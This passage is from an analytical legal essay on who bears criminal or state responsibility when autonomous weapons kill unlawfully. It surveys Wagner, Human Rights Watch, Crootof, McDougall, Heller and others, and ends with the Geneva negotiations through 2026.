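The weaker premise is open to the reply that no weapon is completely predictable. A gunner does not know exactly where a shell will land, so the law considers what the attacker could expect. An officer who can say that an autonomous weapon may mistake a tractor for a tank, but will attack nothing outside a certain valley, is in much the same position. Wagner's argument is strongest where the officer cannot set such limits.

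*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects the claim that unpredictability makes autonomous weapons inherently indiscriminate, arguing that this claim rests on a misunderstanding of what the principle of distinction requires. Even if that is right, it only answers an objection to the weapon's lawfulness. A court could still be unable to decide who should be held responsible when a lawful weapon kills the wrong person.

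### The wounded soldiers

One of Wagner's examples is a weapon that fires on soldiers too badly wounded to fight. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of action, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Such an attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows the person is out of action.

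The first possibility is that somebody programmed the weapon to do this. Wagner suggests the programmer might have wanted to free the weapon from watching over the wounded, so that it could be more useful elsewhere, or to frighten onlookers. In his view, the programmer acted with a guilty mind, so the difficulties about negligence do not arise. Schmitt and Thurnher would also hold the programmer accountable, along with any superior who knew or should have known and did nothing. Human Rights Watch accepted in 2014 that the law could deal with people who intentionally built or misused such weapons.

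The prosecutor might still have to link the programmer's act to an armed conflict, because a war crime has to take place in the context of one and the programmer may have written the code in peacetime. The officer who launched the weapon may not have known about the instruction, and would then be innocent.

Suppose nobody intended the violation. One contractor's code ends an attack when the target lies still, and another's detects movement with a heat camera. A wounded soldier rolls over to press on his wound. The software classifies the movement as a man taking aim, and the weapon fires again. Nobody had tested how the two pieces of code work together when the target is wounded.

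Wagner's analysis concerns cases where the weapon follows its code and the consequences are unforeseen, not cases of malfunction or tampering. He would not hold the machine responsible. He would look first at the officers who set the parameters, and a programmer or supervisor might also be liable if they had been negligent in developing the software. But he does not guarantee that anyone would be guilty, so he wants responsibility settled before deployment.

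Human Rights Watch would judge the attack by what the weapon did when it fired, so it could call the killing unlawful and still expect everyone to escape punishment. It sees that outcome as a reason to prohibit the weapon.

Schmitt and Thurnher would look mainly at whether launching the weapon was reasonable, and if it was, they would probably find no crime. They also propose, as a rule of thumb, that the weapon should not attack if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would be too uncertain to attack. They wrote this about civilians, but it also works for the wounded. A soldier who saw a blurred figure roll over might well wait. If so, somebody set the weapon to attack with too little certainty, and a court could ask whether the commander knew that.

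The same authors point out that a machine does not need to protect its own life. A soldier may shoot a wounded enemy for fear of a hidden grenade, but engineers could program a machine to hold its fire until somebody shoots at it. This is a good reason to think autonomous weapons might treat the wounded better than soldiers do, provided that engineers write that instruction and an army is willing to lose the machines.

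*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also disputes the objection that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot recognise people who are out of action. The paper's position has some merit, because an artillery crew shelling a trench need not establish which of the soldiers in it have already been hit. But a weapon that picks out one man and fires at him a second time is more like a rifleman than a shell, and a rifleman who can see that his target is wounded has to stop firing.

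Rebecca Crootof makes a similar distinction between the two versions in her 2016 article *War Torts*. She considers the case easy when a commander orders improper use or ignores a known crime, and hard when the weapon commits a serious violation but no individual acted intentionally or recklessly.

The hard case can quickly become easier. The first time the weapon shoots a wounded soldier, the result is unforeseen. Once a report of it reaches headquarters, an officer who sends out the same version knows about the risk. The officer also cannot easily claim that the problem was confined to one machine, because, as Wagner remarks, every machine with the same code has the same fault. Knowing about a risk may still fall short of the knowledge that the grave breach requires, but a court would have far more evidence against the officer than it had after the first death.

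### Conditions instead of a ban

Wagner shares much of Human Rights Watch's pessimism. He thinks that with current technology, autonomous weapons could be used lawfully in only a very narrow set of situations, and that there are important ethical reasons against them. He also argues that they would make war less risky for political leaders and easier to justify to the public. But in the article he does not endorse the treaty that Human Rights Watch wanted.

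Wagner recommends that states not deploy a fully autonomous system until the country developing it has determined that it complies with international law. The ethical and political issues must also have satisfactory answers that the international community would generally support. This is closer to a conditional moratorium on deployment than to a ban, and it does not restrict research.

Schmitt and Thurnher had argued that a ban could not be supported on grounds of law, policy or operational good sense, and that it was premature because no such weapon had got past the design stage. They had also criticised Wagner's 2012 draft for concluding that legal limits would make the weapons useless. They replied that humans would still make the subjective judgements the law requires, only earlier. Wagner agrees that the judgements would be made earlier, but he thinks this is what makes it hard to assign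 responsibility.

How restrictive Wagner's recommendation would be in practice depends on who applies it. The country developing the weapon would check its own compliance with the law, and having paid for the weapon, it would have an interest in finding that it complies. The requirement of general international support is much harder to meet. If Wagner means that most states must accept the answers, a few determined manufacturers could not meet it on their own, and the moratorium might last about as long as a ban.

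## Proposals to close the gap, 2015–2026

Wagner wanted states to settle who would be responsible for an autonomous weapon before they deployed it. That does not resolve the case in which everyone does their job properly and the weapon still kills the wrong people. Wagner has since written the entry on autonomous weapon systems in the *Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law*, but other lawyers have made the main proposals for dealing with that case.

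### A crime without a criminal

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) starts by dividing a crime into the act and the mental element. A machine can perform the act, for example by killing a soldier who is trying to surrender, but it cannot intend anything.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one. In 2012 Human Rights Watch thought the doctrine would probably cover a commander who recklessly deployed a dangerous weapon. By 2015 it thought the doctrine would never apply to a machine's acts, which is the better reading.

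Even if a court overlooked the lack of an underlying crime, it would have to decide what the commander should have known. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that commanders must investigate only once they have information alarming enough to justify it. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would count as a warning about every robot of the same model. It also asks whether a robot's mistaking a civilian for a fighter would count as a warning about its proportionality assessments. Until a commander received a warning, the robot could repeat the act without anyone having a duty to stop it. A court can at least try a human soldier for the first offence.

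Human Rights Watch is equally doubtful about lawsuits. After the US warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the US government and makers of the ship's air-defence system. They lost against both, because both were immune from suits over combat activities. Without that immunity, the families would still have had to prove a defect. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills a civilian, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as its designers intended.

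One way around these obstacles is a no-fault fund, like those that compensate people injured by vaccines. Victims would have to prove only that the weapon had harmed them. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this. It also points out that such funds usually exist to make a risky but valuable product easier to use, and doubts that these weapons are that valuable. Its main objection is that victims would be compensated without anyone being blamed.

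A fund would pay the surviving relatives of the family killed while unloading irrigation pipes, who would otherwise probably get nothing. A government could set one up and still support a ban.

### Making the state pay

Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) accepts most of this account of criminal law but draws the opposite conclusion. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons are too useful for a ban to succeed and may turn out to be more humane than soldiers, but will inevitably cause terrible accidents. One of Crootof's examples is an armed vessel that patrols a set area for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship.

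Crootof compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when machines began injuring large numbers of strangers nobody had meant to hurt. Courts responded by developing modern tort law, under which a person who causes harm can owe the victim compensation without having committed a crime. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Pricing harm makes sense when society wants an activity to continue but with fewer accidents.

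In the 2016 article, a "war tort" is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. The state that used the weapon would pay compensation. If the attack was also a war crime, a court could try the individual responsible as well.

Crootof argues for strict liability, which suits unintended harm because victims don't have to prove negligence. In the cruise ship case, that proof would require the victims' families to reconstruct what dozens of programmers, testers and officers should have foreseen, mostly from records that the navy holds. The state also chooses the weapon, pays for its testing and decides where to send it, so it is well placed to reduce accidents. It would be unjust to imprison an officer for something unforeseeable, but it is much easier to justify making a government pay for a risk it chose to run.

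But strict liability removes only the need to prove fault, and the claimant in the 2016 scheme still has to show a violation of the law. If Schmitt and Thurnher are right to judge an attack by what the commander could reasonably expect, the careful launch in the irrigation case was lawful, and the state would owe nothing. Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), addresses this problem. It starts from the fact that no entity is liable for harm in war that is lawful but unintended, and it covers civilian harm from every kind of weapon.

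Under Crootof's scheme, the state would pay even if none of the individuals on Wagner's list could be taken to court. The scheme does less to address Wagner's fear that personal responsibility will become too diluted to deter anyone. Having to pay compensation may lead a ministry to demand better tests, but the captain who launches the weapon doesn't pay it.

### The shield on the vehicle

A month after Crootof's first article, Michael Kurt Riepl (2016) described a gap that already existed. His post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, *War crimes without criminal accountability?*, used the example of the active protection system, a device on a vehicle that detects an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and destroys it with a blast like a shotgun's. Once the driver has switched it on, it operates on its own. Riepl imagined one malfunctioning in a crowded place and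 firing into a group of civilians.

The officer who activated the system clearly caused the deaths, since it would not have fired otherwise, but the mental element is harder to prove. At most, the officer foresaw a misfire as a likely outcome and went ahead anyway, a state of mind that civil-law countries call *dolus eventualis* and that resembles recklessness. The Rome Statute seems to exclude it. Most officers would not have foreseen even that, because they don't know the algorithm well enough to say when it is likely to fail.

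Riepl thinks it would be wrong to stretch the concept to convict the officers in charge. If a generally reliable soldier suddenly shot a civilian, few people would call the officer in charge a murderer. Replacing the soldier with a machine does not make the officer guiltier, especially if the machine fails less often than soldiers do.

The example is awkward for Wagner's three classes of weapon. The device reacts to a type of incoming object, much like the sentry guns and sensing munitions that Wagner called automated, and he did not think automation made it harder to say who was responsible. A reader made a related objection beneath the post, arguing that a misfire is an ordinary weapon fault with no special connection to autonomy. Riepl replied that the label does not matter, because whenever a weapon takes over something people used to do, a prosecutor has to prove that the person behind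 it still knew what it would do. A soldier who lays a mine by a village knows that it will probably hurt somebody, but a driver who turns on a protective shield does not expect it to. On this view, Wagner was wrong to tie responsibility to the class of weapon, because it depends on what the user could expect the weapon to do.

Riepl sees two options for states. They can accept that nobody will be criminally responsible in such cases and rely on state responsibility, which requires no intent. Or they can create criminal liability for negligence in international law, as many countries' own laws do for negligent homicide.

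### Negligence as a war crime

The second option has precedents. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecution for negligent war crimes.

In the 2016 *War Torts*, Crootof argues against making negligence enough for a war crime. Lethal accidents are common in war, so under that rule "every commander would be a war criminal" and the label would lose its force. It would also be hard to justify applying the rule only to autonomous weapons when careless use of other weapons causes the same harm.

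The first objection seems exaggerated. American military law already punishes culpably negligent killing, as Crootof notes, without making every officer a criminal. An international offence could likewise require gross carelessness. The second objection may be correct, but some people would welcome the result, since a family killed by a carelessly aimed shell has as good a claim to justice as one killed by a robot.

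A negligence offence would help with several of the cases that troubled Wagner. A commander who never opened the test reports could face a charge, and so could a programmer who skipped an obvious test, though Wagner's doubts about proving a programmer's negligence would remain. The offence would not apply to a commander who read the reports, checked the area and set a low limit on civilian harm.

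### Whether state responsibility is enough

That commander's victims are left with only Riepl's first option. McFarland (2020), in *Accountability*, a chapter of a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, finds that autonomy would not greatly affect how state responsibility works, but thinks state responsibility is unlikely to be enough to restrain violations.

There are good reasons to agree. States rarely admit wrongdoing in war, and a claim usually needs another government willing to press it, which doesn't help villagers whose own army sent the weapon. A general whose career depends on winning may also care little about a payment the foreign ministry makes ten years later.

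McFarland denies that there is an accountability gap that would make the law ineffective. In a 2017 doctoral thesis, he argued that anyone who uses a weapon without being able to take the required precautions already breaks the law, while anyone who does take them exercises enough control to be responsible. The first claim is convincing, but the second confuses control with guilt, because a court would acquit a commander who controlled the launch but took the required precautions.

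### Amending the criminal law

McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, noticed that McFarland goes on in the thesis to describe highly autonomous weapons for which no individual would be criminally responsible, without explaining the inconsistency. McDougall is a former legal adviser to the Australian government who helped negotiate amendments to the Rome Statute. In the article, published in the Melbourne Journal of International Law, McDougall tests proposed reforms on a deliberately hard case. The weapon has passed its legal review and tests, nobody has misused it, and it unexpectedly kills civilians unlawfully before anyone can stop it.

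Peter Margulies, an American law professor, would extend command responsibility to the supervision of machines. Commanders would have to employ technical experts, monitor the weapon in real time, review its results often, and limit how long and how far it operates. Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who buy and field the weapon responsible if its review failed in a way they could have foreseen. Neha Jain would hold the commander who authorised the weapon's deployment responsible if that commander's failure to notice a serious risk was a gross departure from reasonable care.

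Corn's proposal would hold legally responsible the decision-makers who approve a weapon for military use, a group on Wagner's 2012 list. McDougall accepts that these people may bear more responsibility than the soldier who was told to switch the weapon on. But all these proposals depend on somebody's lack of care, so they don't cover the hard case, in which a weapon breaks the law even though nobody was careless.

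The scholar Hin-Yan Liu's proposal does cover the gap. Liu compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. The law punishes the recruiter for using child soldiers, and Liu would similarly make it a crime to introduce an autonomous weapon onto the battlefield at all. McDougall replies that this would effectively ban the weapons.

McDougall concludes that the accountability gap does not settle whether states should prohibit autonomous weapons. If states want somebody to be criminally responsible whenever such a weapon kills civilians unlawfully, they can amend the law to say so. Every weapon crime in the Rome Statute rests on an earlier prohibition, and McDougall thinks this order is right because states should decide whether to outlaw something before they decide whether to punish it. The absence of a punishment is therefore no reason to outlaw a weapon. If it were, states would also have to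 ban human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians unlawfully without anyone being guilty of a crime.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the gap as sufficient grounds for a ban. It is less reassuring about whether the gap can be closed. In McDougall's own survey, the reforms that require fault leave the hard case unresolved, and the one that resolves it would convict people who took every precaution. A state might reasonably find both results unacceptable and decide not to use the weapon. That would be a policy choice, as McDougall says, but the gap would be one of the reasons for it.

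Wagner's position holds up better against this than Human Rights Watch's, because he had asked for conditions on deployment. McDougall thinks policymakers must decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk to civilians and, if not, whom to hold responsible when civilians are harmed. Wagner had asked for much the same decision, but wanted it made before anyone used the weapon.

### Machine mistakes and human mistakes

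Heller (2023) writes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that armies had by then used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, though it was not always clear whether they had switched that mode on. He quotes Wagner's 2014 article on whether robots make it easier to go to war, but does not discuss the article in his section on accountability.

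Heller argues that critics blame machines for a gap that human soldiers create too. If wind unexpectedly carries a bomb aimed at a military base into a nearby town, the bombardier has committed no war crime. A soldier who shoots a small child after honestly mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade hasn't committed one either, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. For Heller, the only question is therefore whether autonomous weapons will make more of these unpunishable errors than people do, and he expects that they eventually won't.

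Heller also responds to what Wagner called organized irresponsibility, suggesting that having many people involved may make a conviction easier because only one of them needs to have known about the danger. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills police officers. The military officer who launched it did not know this could happen, but the programmer had seen the same mistake in testing. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

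McDougall, discussing programmers, points out that a person can be an accessory only to a crime that somebody else has committed. In this example, however, the launching officer is innocent and the machine cannot commit a crime, so the programmer cannot be an accessory. A prosecutor would have to show that the programmer committed the crime through the innocent officer, which is easier to prove if the programmer wanted the police dead than if he merely kept quiet about a fault.

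Heller is more persuasive about superiors. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a prosecutor need not identify the individual who committed the crime, as long as that person belonged to a group under the accused's control. So a programming team could not protect its boss by refusing to say who wrote the code. But the rule still requires that somebody on the team committed a crime, and Wagner also worries about cases in which each person knew one harmless-looking fact and nobody put the facts together.

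The comparison with soldiers also covers only war crimes. An American court-martial could try the soldier who shot the child for culpably negligent killing. If software made the same mistake, the court would have to find someone who was careless in building or launching the weapon, and there may be no such person. Autonomous weapons do seem to widen the gap at that lower level of blame.

### The 2025 reply

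Bo answered Heller in the same journal's online edition in May 2025. Her main objection is that armies combine people and machines rather than choosing between them, and that the errors come from the combination. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants for a human to approve. A source quoted by *+972 Magazine* said that approval took about 20 seconds, mostly to check that the target was male.

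Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorises each strike. But its users resemble the operator Wagner worried about in 2014, who is in charge of so many machines that the word "operator" means little. Human approval makes it easy to identify a defendant, but it doesn't help prove what that person knew.

Bo also doubts that anyone can carry out Heller's test, since there are no good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong. This is a serious problem for Heller's argument, which depends on comparing human and machine error rates, and equally for critics who assume that the machines will be worse.

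Bo concedes that people already escape blame in ordinary targeting. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame the commander's pressure for a casualty estimate, the commander can blame the estimate, and everyone can blame poor intelligence. Heller takes such failures as a reason not to single out machines, but Bo thinks they show that the law needs to change whether or not machines are involved.

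Bo expects prosecutors to focus less on people who deliberately attack civilians and more on supervisors who fail to intervene. She expects their cases to depend less on intent than on whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk. She also warns against blaming the nearest human by default. Studies of aviation accidents found that responsibility remained focused on the pilot even as automation took over more of the work of flying. Wagner saw the same danger in convicting a nominal operator. Bo identifies what the law should reconsider but does not propose a new rule, and a commander who could not have foreseen the error would still be acquitted under a test of foreseeable risk.

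### Geneva, 2018–2026

States have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for over a decade. In 2018 their experts agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and that armies must operate new weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, took the first point as settled and asked how states would ensure accountability in practice.

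The 2018 wording requires humans to answer for the weapon but doesn't specify whether that means the programmer, the procurement official or the officer who launches it, or how much care each owes. Wagner had made a similar criticism of the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate care".

Many states and campaigners want the rules to require "meaningful human control", partly to ensure that somebody is responsible. But as Crootof pointed out in 2016, a well-trained operator with good information and a thoroughly tested weapon may still see it commit a serious violation. An investigator would then know who was in control but be unable to prove a crime.

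In 2023 governments gave their experts in Geneva a mandate to formulate elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons and to report to a review conference in 2026. The mandate does not allocate responsibility. To do what Wagner asked, the instrument would have to specify who approves the tests, who sets the limits of a mission, and who compensates the victims when the people in both roles did their work properly.

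The mandate also left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding one. A nonbinding text might still lead armies to assign these duties in their own regulations, but it would not by itself allow a court to convict anyone or require a state to pay.
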